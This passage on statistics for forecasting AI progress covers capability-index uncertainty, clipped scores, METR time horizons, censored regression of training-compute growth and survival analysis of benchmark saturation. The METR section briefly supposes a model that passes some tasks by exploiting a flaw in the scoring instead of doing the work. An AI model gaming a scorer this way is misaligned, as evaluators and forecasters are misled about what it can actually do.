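To compare two models, a forecaster can count the share of sets in which one is ahead, which accounts for correlated errors that two separate intervals don't show. Take two invented models with ECIs of 155 and 157, each with a 90% interval of 3 points either way. If their errors were independent, the model at 157 would have a 78% chance of being better. If both were scored on the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty would move both ECIs in the same direction, and a correlation of 0.7 would raise that chance to 92%.

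The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes that the noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ is 10 points for ARC-AGI, an assumed value, the noise around the invented model's predicted 88% is 6.5 points. Combined with the uncertainty in its ECI, this gives a 90% interval of roughly 75% to 97% for the missing score, more than twice as wide as the range from the ECI alone.

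Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty in Epoch AI's new index (ECI), because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A forecaster who weights models by the precision of their ECI would give those two infinite weight, and the trend line would have to pass through both. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. The table should therefore record the date of each value.

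### Floors and ceilings

Near the top of the scale, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is about five times larger at 95% because the curve is about five times flatter there. It would be only 2.3 times larger if the noise shrank towards the ends of the scale, as in the Bayesian ECI, so the uncertainty of a nearly perfect result depends heavily on the assumed noise.

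The formula gives a score of 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting, and scores of zero to 0.1%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

The value used to clip a perfect score can affect a model's estimated ECI. For example, a model with a perfect score on a benchmark with a σ of 10 points might have an expected score of 90% or 99%. Under Epoch AI's formulas, clipping the perfect score to 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes 99% about 145 times more likely relative to 90%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those two expected scores are 11 ECI points apart. The model's other scores will limit the effect. Epoch AI only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that have only capped results.

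A forecaster can avoid choosing a clipped value by turning the perfect score into a bound. Suppose that a model answers all 50 questions on a test correctly. If its true success rate were 94.2%, it would do this only 5% of the time, so 94.2% is a 95% lower limit on the rate. With ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, the limit on capability is

145.4 + ln(0.942 / 0.058) / 0.21 ≈ 158.7

and the entry is [158.7, ∞). Treating the result as a measured 99.9% would instead put the model's ECI at 178.

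A benchmark's difficulty is also uncertain when scores are near zero. If a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new test, the test's difficulty is about 169 if the slope is 0.21 and about 199 if the slope is 0.08. The highest ECI of any model has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the forecast dates for a 50% score would be about two years apart. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on those benchmarks are still on the flat part of the curve.

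The floor and ceiling of a benchmark's scores aren't always 0% and 100%. Random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a model whose capability matches the test's difficulty should score 60%, the midpoint. A model that scores 27% on such a test may be doing no better than guessing.

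### METR's time horizons

Time horizons have no maximum, but the available tasks still limit how long a horizon anyone can measure. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. It then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A simple form of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

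where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR reports a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It says "at least" because it doesn't consider its current tasks reliable for measuring longer horizons. The 16 hours is therefore a limit of the test and not a hard lower bound on the model's horizon, so the interval can extend below it. The interval describes the statistical uncertainty of the fitted horizon, assuming that the curve has the right shape even for tasks longer than those METR can use.

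A hypothetical example shows how weak that assumption can be. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 6 of 10. With k = 1, its horizon is 24 hours. One more success would raise the horizon to 37 hours. With the original 6 successes but k = 0.5, it would be 36 hours. Only results on longer tasks could show which estimate is right.

METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end is more trustworthy, since METR has tasks of around that length but can't reliably test at 55 hours. A cautious entry is therefore [8.5, ∞) hours, with a note that METR describes the figure as "at least 16". If this is a 95% interval, as METR's usually are, 8.5 hours is a 97.5% lower limit. Combining the two statements into [16, 55] would wrongly treat the limit of the test as a fact about the model. Entering exactly 16 hours would make progress seem to stop once models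 exceeded what the tasks could measure.

METR also reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each of three scoring rules. Different rules can give different horizons when some runs are neither clear successes nor clear failures, for example because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks, with 8 honest successes, 4 successes by exploiting a flaw and 8 failures. With k = 1, the horizons are:

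| Treatment of the 4 disputed runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5.3 hours |
| Leave out | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 hours |
| Count as successes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 hours |

These three values would still differ after more attempts, because each rule measures something different. Their average would not be a horizon under any rule, and their range is not a credible interval. A forecaster should record each value in a separate row and use the one that follows the same rule as the rest of the trend.

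Outsiders can also estimate a horizon from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues fitted

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

to about 60% of the models with both a capability estimate and a time horizon, and tested it on the others. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-5's capability on their scale is 2.65, which gives about three hours. An error of 0.1 in capability would change the estimated horizon by a factor of 1.45.

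*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses a fitted curve to estimate time horizons for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 from their scores on Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic publishes this version, which includes internal benchmarks, only as a chart, so the scores had to be read off the chart. Each estimate combines the errors of the chart reading, the index and the fitted curve. Nobody can properly check the curve above 16 hours until METR has longer tasks, so these estimates can't replace measurements.

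### Using imputed scores in a trend

A forecaster can include an imputed (estimated) score in a benchmark's trend if the model has measured scores on similar tests and the imputation method has worked on models newer than the data it was fitted to. The forecaster also needs some reason to think the developer isn't withholding a bad result. This last condition isn't met when a company that usually publishes coding scores releases a model without any.

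Using scores predicted from a model's ECI to calculate the index would be circular, as would testing a benchmark trend against compute that was itself inferred from scores. Trends in the ECI over time avoid this problem if the index is calculated from measured scores, because Epoch AI doesn't use release dates or training compute to calculate it.

The error has to go into the trend with the estimate, or the line will look more certain than it is. A standard way to do this is multiple imputation. The forecaster draws each missing score at random from its predicted distribution, fits the trend, and repeats the process m times. All of one model's missing scores should come from the same draw of its capability, because an error in that capability moves them together. The variance of the final slope is then

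W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average squared standard error of the slope within the separate fits, and B is the variance of the slope between them. Suppose that 20 fits give an average slope of 0.80 logits a year, with a standard error of 0.10 in each, and that the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.08. The combined standard error is √(0.0100 + 1.05 × 0.0064) ≈ 0.13. A forecaster who filled each gap with a single best guess would have reported about 0.10.

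## Fitting a growth trend to intervals and bounds

Least squares needs one number for each model. A forecaster whose table contains bounds and ranges must drop those rows, guess a value for each, or use a method that accepts intervals. Censored regression, one such method, fits the line that makes the recorded intervals most probable.

### The likelihood of a line

The model is the straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a term for scatter:

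y = α + βt + ε

Here y is the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, t is its release date, β is again the growth in OOM a year, and ε is the model's distance from the line. Analysts usually assume that these distances follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The line's height at date t is μ = α + βt.

For any choice of α, β and σ, the forecaster can work out how probable each entry in the table would be:

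| Entry | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exactly y | φ((y − μ)/σ) / σ |
| At least L | 1 − Φ((L − μ)/σ) |
| At most U | Φ((U − μ)/σ) |
| Between L and U | Φ((U − μ)/σ) − Φ((L − μ)/σ) |

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. An exact value contributes a height, or density, because a continuous quantity has no chance of equalling any one number exactly. A bound contributes the probability of lying on the permitted side of it, and an interval the probability of lying inside it. A missing value could be anything, so it contributes 1 and has no effect on the fit.

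We multiply the contributions to get the likelihood, then search numerically for the α, β and σ that maximize it. Multiplying is correct only if the models scatter independently around the line. The method also assumes that we learn only a bound from a censored entry, which is false if developers withhold figures for being large.

The Tobit model is the special case in which every censored value has the same known limit. The economist James Tobin developed it to study household spending, which can't fall below zero. A table that gives exact compute for models up to 10^25 FLOP and only "above 10^25" for the rest also has a single limit. Statisticians usually call the general version, with different limits for different rows, interval regression.

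### Four invented models

Suppose the largest models of years 0, 1 and 2 have log10 training compute values of 25.0, 25.6 and 26.2. For year 3, the developer confirms only that its model took at least 10^26 FLOP, so the log value is at least 26.0. The first three points lie exactly on a line that rises 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, which means compute grows by a factor of about 4 each year.

A forecaster who enters 26.0 as an exact value and uses least squares estimates growth of 0.36 OOM a year, or 2.3 times a year. Growth then seems to have nearly halved, although the developer's statement contains no evidence of a slowdown.

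In the censored fit, the old line passes through 26.8 in year 3. If σ is 0.3, the probability of a value of at least 26.0 is Φ(0.8/0.3), or 0.996, so the bound has almost no effect on the fit and the slope stays at 0.60.

An upper limit can change the fit much more. The old line gives a probability of only 0.023 that the year-3 model took at most 10^26.2 FLOP, because 26.2 is two standard deviations below the line's prediction of 26.8. Adding this limit lowers the best-fit slope to 0.35. Entering 26.2 as an exact value would give a slope of 0.42, which is too high because the true value could be well below the limit.

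| Year-3 entry | Probability on the old line | Fitted slope (OOM a year) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 26.0 | 0.996 | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| At most 26.2 | 0.023 | 0.35 | 2.2 times |
| At least 27.4 | 0.023 | 0.85 | 7.1 times |

Bounds affect a fitted trend most when they rule out the values it predicted. Many confirmations that new models exceed 10^25 FLOP would change the forecast very little, since any plausible trend passed that level years ago.

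Substitution also makes the estimate look too precise. With σ at 0.3, the 90% interval for the substituted fit is 1.4 to 3.8 times a year, which excludes the growth rate estimated from the three measured points. Those three points alone give an interval of 1.8 to 8.9 times a year, and adding the lower bound to the fit hardly narrows it.

The example's three points lie exactly on a line, so the likelihood rises without limit as σ approaches zero. The value of σ therefore has to come from outside the data. A forecaster with only a few exact values should take σ from a larger set of models.

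### Estimation error and ratios

A Bayesian version of the same regression starts with a prior distribution for α, β and σ and produces thousands of plausible lines instead of one best line. In the invented example, with σ fixed and no prior preference between lines, the average slope is 0.62, slightly higher than 0.60 because the lower bound penalizes only the flatter lines.

The main advantage is that the forecaster can describe each kind of evidence separately. Most entries for recent models are outside estimates, which have their own errors. An estimate whose error has standard deviation s scatters around the line with variance σ² + s². In Epoch AI's confidence classes, s is about 0.29 OOM for a Confident value and 0.91 OOM for a Speculative one. If σ is 0.3 OOM, a Confident estimate gets about five times as much weight as a Speculative one, and an exact figure gets about ten times as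 much as a Speculative one.

Bounds from unreliable sources need similar treatment. Suppose the source of the upper limit of 26.2 has a 10% chance of being wrong about which side of it the model is on. Under the old line, the source's report then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.023 + 0.1 × 0.977, or 0.12. That is about five times the probability of the hard bound, so the report lowers the slope less than a hard bound would.

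A developer's ratio links two rows of the table. If the true log values of models A and B are y_A and y_B, the statement that B took ten times the compute of A adds the condition

y_B − y_A = 1,

or a narrow distribution around 1 if "ten times" was a round number. Suppose that B came out two years after A and that outsiders know the compute of each to within a factor of three. With independent errors, growth from A to B could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.9 times a year. With the exact ratio it is 3.2 times a year, however wrong the two estimates are. The trend remains less certain than that, because either model could lie well off the line.

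Errors that several estimates share are more dangerous than independent ones, because averaging doesn't reduce them. If every recent estimate uses the same assumption about utilization, the Bayesian model should include a single unknown error that shifts them all together.

### Bounds that need no distribution

A forecaster who doesn't want to assume a bell curve can ask only which slopes are possible. Suppose that an early model's log compute is in [25.0, 25.5] and a later one's, three years on, is in [26.5, 27.5]. The slowest possible growth runs from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second:

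(26.5 − 25.5) / 3 = 0.33 OOM a year, or 2.2 times.

The fastest runs from the bottom of the first to the top of the second:

(27.5 − 25.0) / 3 = 0.83 OOM a year, or 6.8 times.

If the four limits are correct, growth from one model to the other averaged between 2.2 and 6.8 times a year. This holds however the probability is spread within each interval, however the errors are related, and whether or not growth was steady. If the limits come from two 90% credible intervals, there is at least an 80% chance that both intervals contain their true values, even if the errors are related.

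This safety makes the range wide. Over another three years, growth of 2.2 times a year would multiply compute by 10, while growth of 6.8 times a year would multiply it by 316. Assuming that every value within each interval is equally likely and that the errors are independent gives a narrower 90% range of 2.6 to 5.7 times a year, but the narrowing comes entirely from those assumptions. When one endpoint has only a lower limit, as in the four-model example, the growth rate has no upper limit, and the method can show only that compute grew by at least 2.2 times a year from year 0 to year 3.

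More models can narrow the range if the trend is straight. Each pair of models gives a minimum and a maximum slope, and a line through all the intervals must stay within the limits from every pair. An extra model halfway through the three years, with an interval of [26.3, 26.6], would narrow the range to growth of 3.4 to 6.3 times a year. But that calculation assumes each model lies exactly on the line, and real models don't. If each could be up to 0.3 OOM above or below the line, the range becomes 1.4 to 10.8 times a year, which is wider than the range from the two endpoints alone.

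Slope bounds are most useful for estimating growth between two particular models and for checking a fitted trend. If a fit implies growth between two models that their hard limits rule out, the fit contains a mistake. For a forecast several years ahead, the range is usually too wide to help choose between plans, and a censored fit with stated assumptions is more useful.

### Evidence from program running times

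Outsiders can't test these methods on withheld compute figures, because they never learn the true values. Computer scientists who predict how long programs take to run have a similar problem, because they stop slow runs at a cutoff, which leaves only a lower bound on the running time. But they can test their predictions by hiding running times that they already know.

In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) built a system that chooses among programs for solving logic problems by predicting how long each would take. They stopped runs after 1,200 seconds and handled the unfinished ones with a procedure from Schmee and Hahn (1979). The procedure first fits a model that treats the cutoffs as real times. It then replaces each cutoff with the average time the model predicts for a run that lasts at least that long, refits, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. On the four invented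 models, the slope rises from 0.36 to 0.47 after one round and 0.52 after two, and it settles at 0.60.

In earlier tests, Xu and colleagues found that dropping unfinished runs and treating them as finished at the cutoff both performed significantly worse than this procedure. Hutter, Xu and colleagues got more mixed results in a later, larger comparison, reported in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012). They took nine sets of running times, hid the times above artificial cutoffs and compared the predictions of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with the true times.

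With one fixed cutoff for all runs, dropping the censored runs gave the largest errors. Substituting the cutoff for the censored values gave smaller errors, but its predictions were good only for times below the cutoff. The Schmee–Hahn procedure had the smallest errors, but its uncertainty estimates were often poor. It filled in similar values, close to the cutoff, for every censored run, so the trees' predictions were too similar.

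When cutoffs varied from problem to problem, substituting was often worse than dropping. The Schmee–Hahn procedure again had the smallest errors, and its uncertainty estimates were now competitive. Hutter and colleagues also tried drawing a random value above each cutoff instead of filling in the average, for the same reason that multiple imputation uses random draws. This version did particularly well when cutoffs varied.

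A forecaster's table usually mixes legal thresholds, chip-time ceilings and reported minimums, so it looks more like the data with varying cutoffs. The results are a good reason not to enter a legal threshold as a model's compute. They are weaker evidence that censored regression will get the trend right, because the researchers set the cutoffs, whereas a developer knows the figure when deciding whether to withhold it. The researchers also had hundreds or thousands of runs, and a forecaster may have twenty models.

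Even with the better method, predictions under a fixed cutoff were unbiased only up to about twice the cutoff. Training compute that grows 5 times a year doubles in about five months. A straight line can extend much further than a random forest, but only because the forecaster assumes the trend stays straight.

### Epoch AI's growth rate

The most widely used trend for training compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, which puts growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and it compounds to a factor of about 10,000 over the period. The 90% interval is 4 to 6 times a year, which compounds over three years to between 64 and 216 times, with a central estimate of 125. This interval describes the uncertainty of the slope, so a forecast for a single model also has to include the scatter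 of models around the line.

The word "frontier" in this figure refers to the five language models with the most training compute. Epoch AI's database uses a wider definition, the ten models of any kind with the most compute at the time of their release. An Epoch AI analysis of data up to May 2024 shows how much the choice of models matters:

| Models included | Period up to May 2024 | Growth a year | Interval |
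|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top 10 at release, any kind | From 2010 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10 at release, any kind | From about 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 |
| All notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models at release | From mid-2020 | 5.0 times | 3.1–7.3 |

Epoch AI attributes the rate of 9.5 to catch-up growth. Language models were small in 2017, grew quickly until they were as large as any other AI models, and then slowed to the frontier's growth rate. The catch-up ended in about 2020, so a forecaster who extended the 9.5 rate from 2024 would have projected growth that was too fast.

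The length of the list affects the growth estimate much less than the definition of the frontier does. For models of any kind since 2010, every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gives growth of 5.15 to 5.44 times a year. Epoch AI's older rule, which counted models whose compute was well above the average for a two-year window, gives 3.7 times a year on the same data.

The intervals in the table are 90% intervals, except perhaps the last, which Epoch AI calls a 90% interval in its main text and an 80% interval in its summary of results. If it is an 80% interval, the matching 90% interval is about 2.7 to 8.2. The current interval of 4 to 6 is narrower in either case, which is plausible with over two more years of data.

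Epoch AI also publishes a growth rate of 4.4 times a year since 2010 for AI models in general. This rate isn't interchangeable with 5 times a year, because over five years the two differ by a factor of 1.9.

### Choosing the frontier when values are uncertain

A model can't be ranked by compute if its developer withholds the figure and nobody has estimated it, so even the largest model in the world would be missing from the top five. When the missing models are large and recent, the fitted slope is too low.

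Estimation error has the opposite effect. A model is more likely to make the list if its estimate is too high than if it is too low, so the listed values are too high on average. Recent estimates are less certain than those from 2020, when developers still published figures, so this bias probably grows with time and makes the slope too steep. There is no general reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

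The Bayesian regression can allow for uncertainty about which models belong in the top five. In each round, the forecaster draws a possible compute value for every model from its interval, ranks the models again, keeps the top five at each release date and fits the line. A model known only to exceed 10^25 FLOP would make the list in only some rounds. Drawing its value requires an assumption about how far above 10^25 it might be, and the forecaster should report how much the slope depends on that assumption.

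The order of the selection steps also matters. To compare Chinese models with others, Epoch AI first took the top 10 models in each group, whatever their type, and then removed those that were not language models. This excluded most language models from before 2020, which were still catching up with other types. Selecting language models first would have kept them.

That comparison also included 11 models whose compute Epoch AI had inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI reports that adding them made no noticeable difference to the result, which is reassuring about the slope but can't show that the 11 estimates are right.

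Epoch AI bootstrapped the intervals in its 2024 analysis by drawing models at random from the dataset, with repeats, and refitting the line 1,000 times. This method captures independent errors in the estimates, because they add to the scatter, but misses an error shared by the recent estimates. Suppose models are spread evenly from 2020 to 2026 and the estimates for the last two years are all off by a factor of two in the same direction. A true growth rate of 5 times a year would then appear as either 4.3 or 5.8, a range almost as wide as the published interval.

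Comparing two models gives a cruder check on the trend. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in May 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between them, or by 3.4 to 5.2 if the Grok 4 estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The list may have been out of date, since it also had an Amazon campus as the largest AI data centre, and Colossus 2 now ranks first on Epoch AI's dashboard. If Grok 4 still held the record, the record had grown only 3.2 times a year since GPT-3. At 5 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The correct entry for the largest run in existence at that date is [5 × 10^26, ∞) FLOP, so 3.2 times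 a year is a lower limit on growth, subject to the error in the Grok 4 estimate.

### What a break in the trend would look like

Trends in training compute have changed before. To look for breaks, Epoch AI compares a single straight line with lines that bend at some date and lines that jump. It chooses between them mainly with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Each segment must contain at least 10 models.

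In the 2024 analysis, growth in the training compute of frontier models of any kind slowed in about 2018. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Growth after the break is 4.2 times a year without them and 3.3 with them, because two very high points just before the break make later growth look slower. Epoch AI left them out as untypical of modern AI. That seems reasonable for a forecast of language models, but a forecaster should make such a choice before seeing which slope it gives.

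For top language models, fitting a trend with a bend in mid-2020 gives growth of 5.0 times a year afterwards, while fitting a jump at the same date gives 6.7. The BIC scores of the two fits differ by only 0.6, and in its later comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI treated differences below 2 as too small to choose between fits. In that comparison, the estimated growth rate outside China ranged from 4.2 to 4.8 times a year depending on the method, and none of the methods is clearly wrong. The rate was 4.8 with no break, 4.4 when a segment could contain as few as 5 models, and 4.3 when Epoch AI took the fit with the lowest BIC. Using only the largest model at each date gave 4.2.

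The next break in the trend could come from the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit in around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length stopped growing and other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and removing a third of the current 0.7 orders of magnitude a year would leave growth of 2.9 times a year. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once.

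Such a slowdown would be hard to see at first. Two years after growth dropped from 5 to 3.6 times a year, the new trend line would be only a factor of two below the old one. A single model could easily be that far off the trend, and a shared estimation error could hide the drop completely. If the top-five list gained five models a year, Epoch AI's procedure would also need two years of data before it could place a break there.

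The selection rule can hide a slowdown for even longer. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and a flagship model trained with less compute than its predecessor doesn't enter the top five. If every leading developer did the same, the list would gain no new models and the fitted slope would not change. The slowdown would appear as a gap at the end of the chart, with no points below the line. A forecaster should therefore also plot the largest known run at regular dates, including dates when it hasn't changed, and find out whether a flat stretch reflects smaller runs or only less disclosure.

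Evidence about chips and spending can show a change sooner than estimates for individual models. According to *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5 times a year. If training compute grows by 5 times a year and runs lengthen by 1.4 times a year, the computing power a run uses at once must grow by 3.6 times a year. The largest run's share of new chips would then have to grow by about 1.4 times a year, or sixfold in five years. The share could grow that fast if it is small now, but not indefinitely.

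The leading developers are still taking a growing share. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute spending was quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Chips also deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the computing power they buy would grow roughly 6.0 and 4.5 times a year. Those figures cover experiments and serving customers as well as training, and rising rental prices would lower them. They are consistent with growth near 5 times a year for now, but a forecast that runs past 2027 should give some probability to growth slowing to around 3 to 3.6 times a year.

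## Estimating when a threshold is crossed with survival analysis

Forecasters can use a growth trend to predict a value at a given date, but many forecasting questions are about when a value will pass a fixed level, such as 90% on a benchmark or 10^27 FLOP in a training run. Some past cases haven't passed that level yet, and leaving them out makes the wait look shorter than it is. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such waiting times. Xu and colleagues trace it to actuaries, who had to estimate lifespans from records that included people still alive.

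### The event, the starting time and the population

Before estimating when a model will reach 90% on a benchmark, a forecaster has to decide which version of the benchmark counts, whether a developer's own test runs count, how much computation the model may use, and whether it must reach 90% in a single run. The last choice matters even at low scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, and 8 different problems (17%) across both runs.

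Waiting times are more comparable across benchmarks when measured from the date the best score first passes 10%, rather than from the benchmark's publication. A benchmark on which the best model scores 60% at publication starts much closer to the threshold than one on which it scores 5%.

The population is every benchmark that could have supplied a waiting time, including those that never reached the threshold. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks and reports finding results at three or more dates for only 51% of them. Crossings on the others are hard to date. If researchers lose interest in benchmarks where models make no progress, scores will have risen faster on the well-documented half. The forecaster should therefore choose benchmarks by a rule that doesn't depend on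 how quickly scores rose.

### Survival, hazard and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

If T is the waiting time, the survival function S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t. It starts at 1, when no benchmark has reached its threshold, and never rises as t increases.

The hazard is the rate of events among the cases still waiting. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, define it as

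h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the density of waiting times at t. With a hazard of 3% a month, about 3% of the benchmarks still below 90% will reach it in the next month. Survival is e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator calculates survival without assuming any shape for the hazard:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all event times tᵢ up to t

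Here dᵢ is the number of events at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of cases still under observation without an event just before tᵢ. A right-censored case counts toward nᵢ until the forecaster's observation of it ends, and its removal does not lower the curve.

Suppose eight invented benchmarks took 10, 14, 14, 20+, 22, 30+, 36 and 40+ months to reach a score of 90%, where + means the benchmark hadn't reached 90% when last observed.

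| Month | Still waiting | Reach 90% | Fraction left | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 14 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 0.625 |
| 22 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.469 |
| 36 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.234 |

Survival first drops below 0.5 at month 22, so the estimated median is 22 months. The median of the five finished cases alone is 14 months. Treating the unfinished cases as if they had finished when last observed gives a median of 21 months, which is close to the estimate, but it also implies that all eight benchmarks reached 90% by month 40. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 23% were still below 90% at that point, and it doesn't cover later months.

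Eight cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual standard error, known as Greenwood's formula, is

S(t) × √(sum of dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)))

which is 0.19 at month 22. The 90% interval for survival at that point is therefore 0.16 to 0.78. The matching interval for the median starts at 14 months and has no upper end, because even at month 36 the data are compatible with half the benchmarks still waiting.

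Forecasters often ask about benchmarks that have been below a threshold for some time. If one has gone 30 months without reaching 90%, its chance of doing so in the next six is 1 − S(36)/S(30), or 50%. That estimate is based on one crossing among two benchmarks. Assuming a constant hazard lets the forecaster use all the data. Five crossings in 186 months of combined waiting time give a hazard of 2.7% a month, and so a six-month chance of 15%. With so few cases, the forecaster can't tell which estimate is better and should report both.

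### Crossings dated only to an interval

The Kaplan–Meier estimator needs an exact date for every event. With training compute, outsiders may learn when a developer released a model above 10^26 FLOP, but the run passed that level some time before the release. The earliest possible date might be when the developer's first large enough cluster started work. Here are five invented developers, with months counted from a common starting date:

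| Developer | Month its first run passed 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 6] |
| B | (3, 9] |
| C | (7, 10] |
| D | (8, 12] |
| E | (14, ∞) |

Developer E hadn't passed the threshold by month 14. Turnbull's estimator, named after the statistician Bruce Turnbull, finds the survival curve that makes these intervals most probable:

1. Find each stretch that begins at some case's lower limit and ends at some case's upper limit, with no other limit in between. Here these are (3, 6], (8, 9] and (14, ∞). Probability placed anywhere else would fit the data no better.
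2. Give each stretch the same probability, one third.
3. Divide each developer among the stretches that its interval contains, in proportion to their current probabilities. B is split equally between (3, 6] and (8, 9], and every other developer belongs to a single stretch.
4. Average over the developers to get new probabilities, here 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they stop changing, at 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20.

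Survival is 0.73 after month 6 and 0.20 after month 9, and the median lies between months 8 and 9. Treating the release dates as the crossing dates would have given a median of 10 months.

The one-month stretch is narrow only because the intervals of B, C and D happen to overlap there, and any of the three developers could have passed the threshold outside it. Turnbull's estimator gives the same curve as Kaplan–Meier if every event has an exact date and the only incomplete cases are right-censored.

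### Sizes known only as "at most"

Both estimators also work for variables other than time. A forecaster might have exact parameter counts for some models and, for others, only upper limits, which are left-censored. Subtracting every value from a number larger than all of them turns the upper limits into lower limits, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator then works as before.

Suppose six invented models have 400, at most 300, 200, at most 100, 70 and 30 billion parameters. Subtracting each figure from 500 turns the upper limits into lower limits, marked with a plus sign, and gives 100, 200+, 300, 400+, 430 and 470. Estimated survival on this reversed scale falls to 0.833 at 100, 0.625 at 300 and 0.313 at 430. It first drops below 0.5 at 430, so the median size is 500 − 430 = 70 billion parameters. Leaving out the two models with upper limits would have given a median of 135 billion, and treating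 the limits as exact sizes would have given 150 billion. The choice of 500 does not affect the result.

If a table has both upper and lower limits, reversing the scale turns each kind into the other, so the table still has both. Turnbull's estimator can use both kinds at once, because each limit is an interval with one open end.

### What goes with saturation

A benchmark can lose its value for comparing models before or after it reaches 90%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks using the scores of the top five models on each. Their saturation index is

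e^(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks at 0.7 or above, which they call high saturation, and 14 of those at 0.9 or above.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included the other properties. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks hid them. Using open-ended answers didn't reduce saturation either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable mainly because they were newer,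 while benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The index depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to calculate the noise as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, which they made to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions. That gap is 4.5 ordinary standard errors, so the models clearly differ, but the index is 0.82. With the actual number of questions, it would be practically zero. In their check, switching to the actual number kept the ranking of benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of benchmarks in the same saturation category. The ranking is therefore more useful than the count of 29. The finding on test size is also partly a result of the formula, because more questions lower the calculated noise and so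 lower the index for any given gap.

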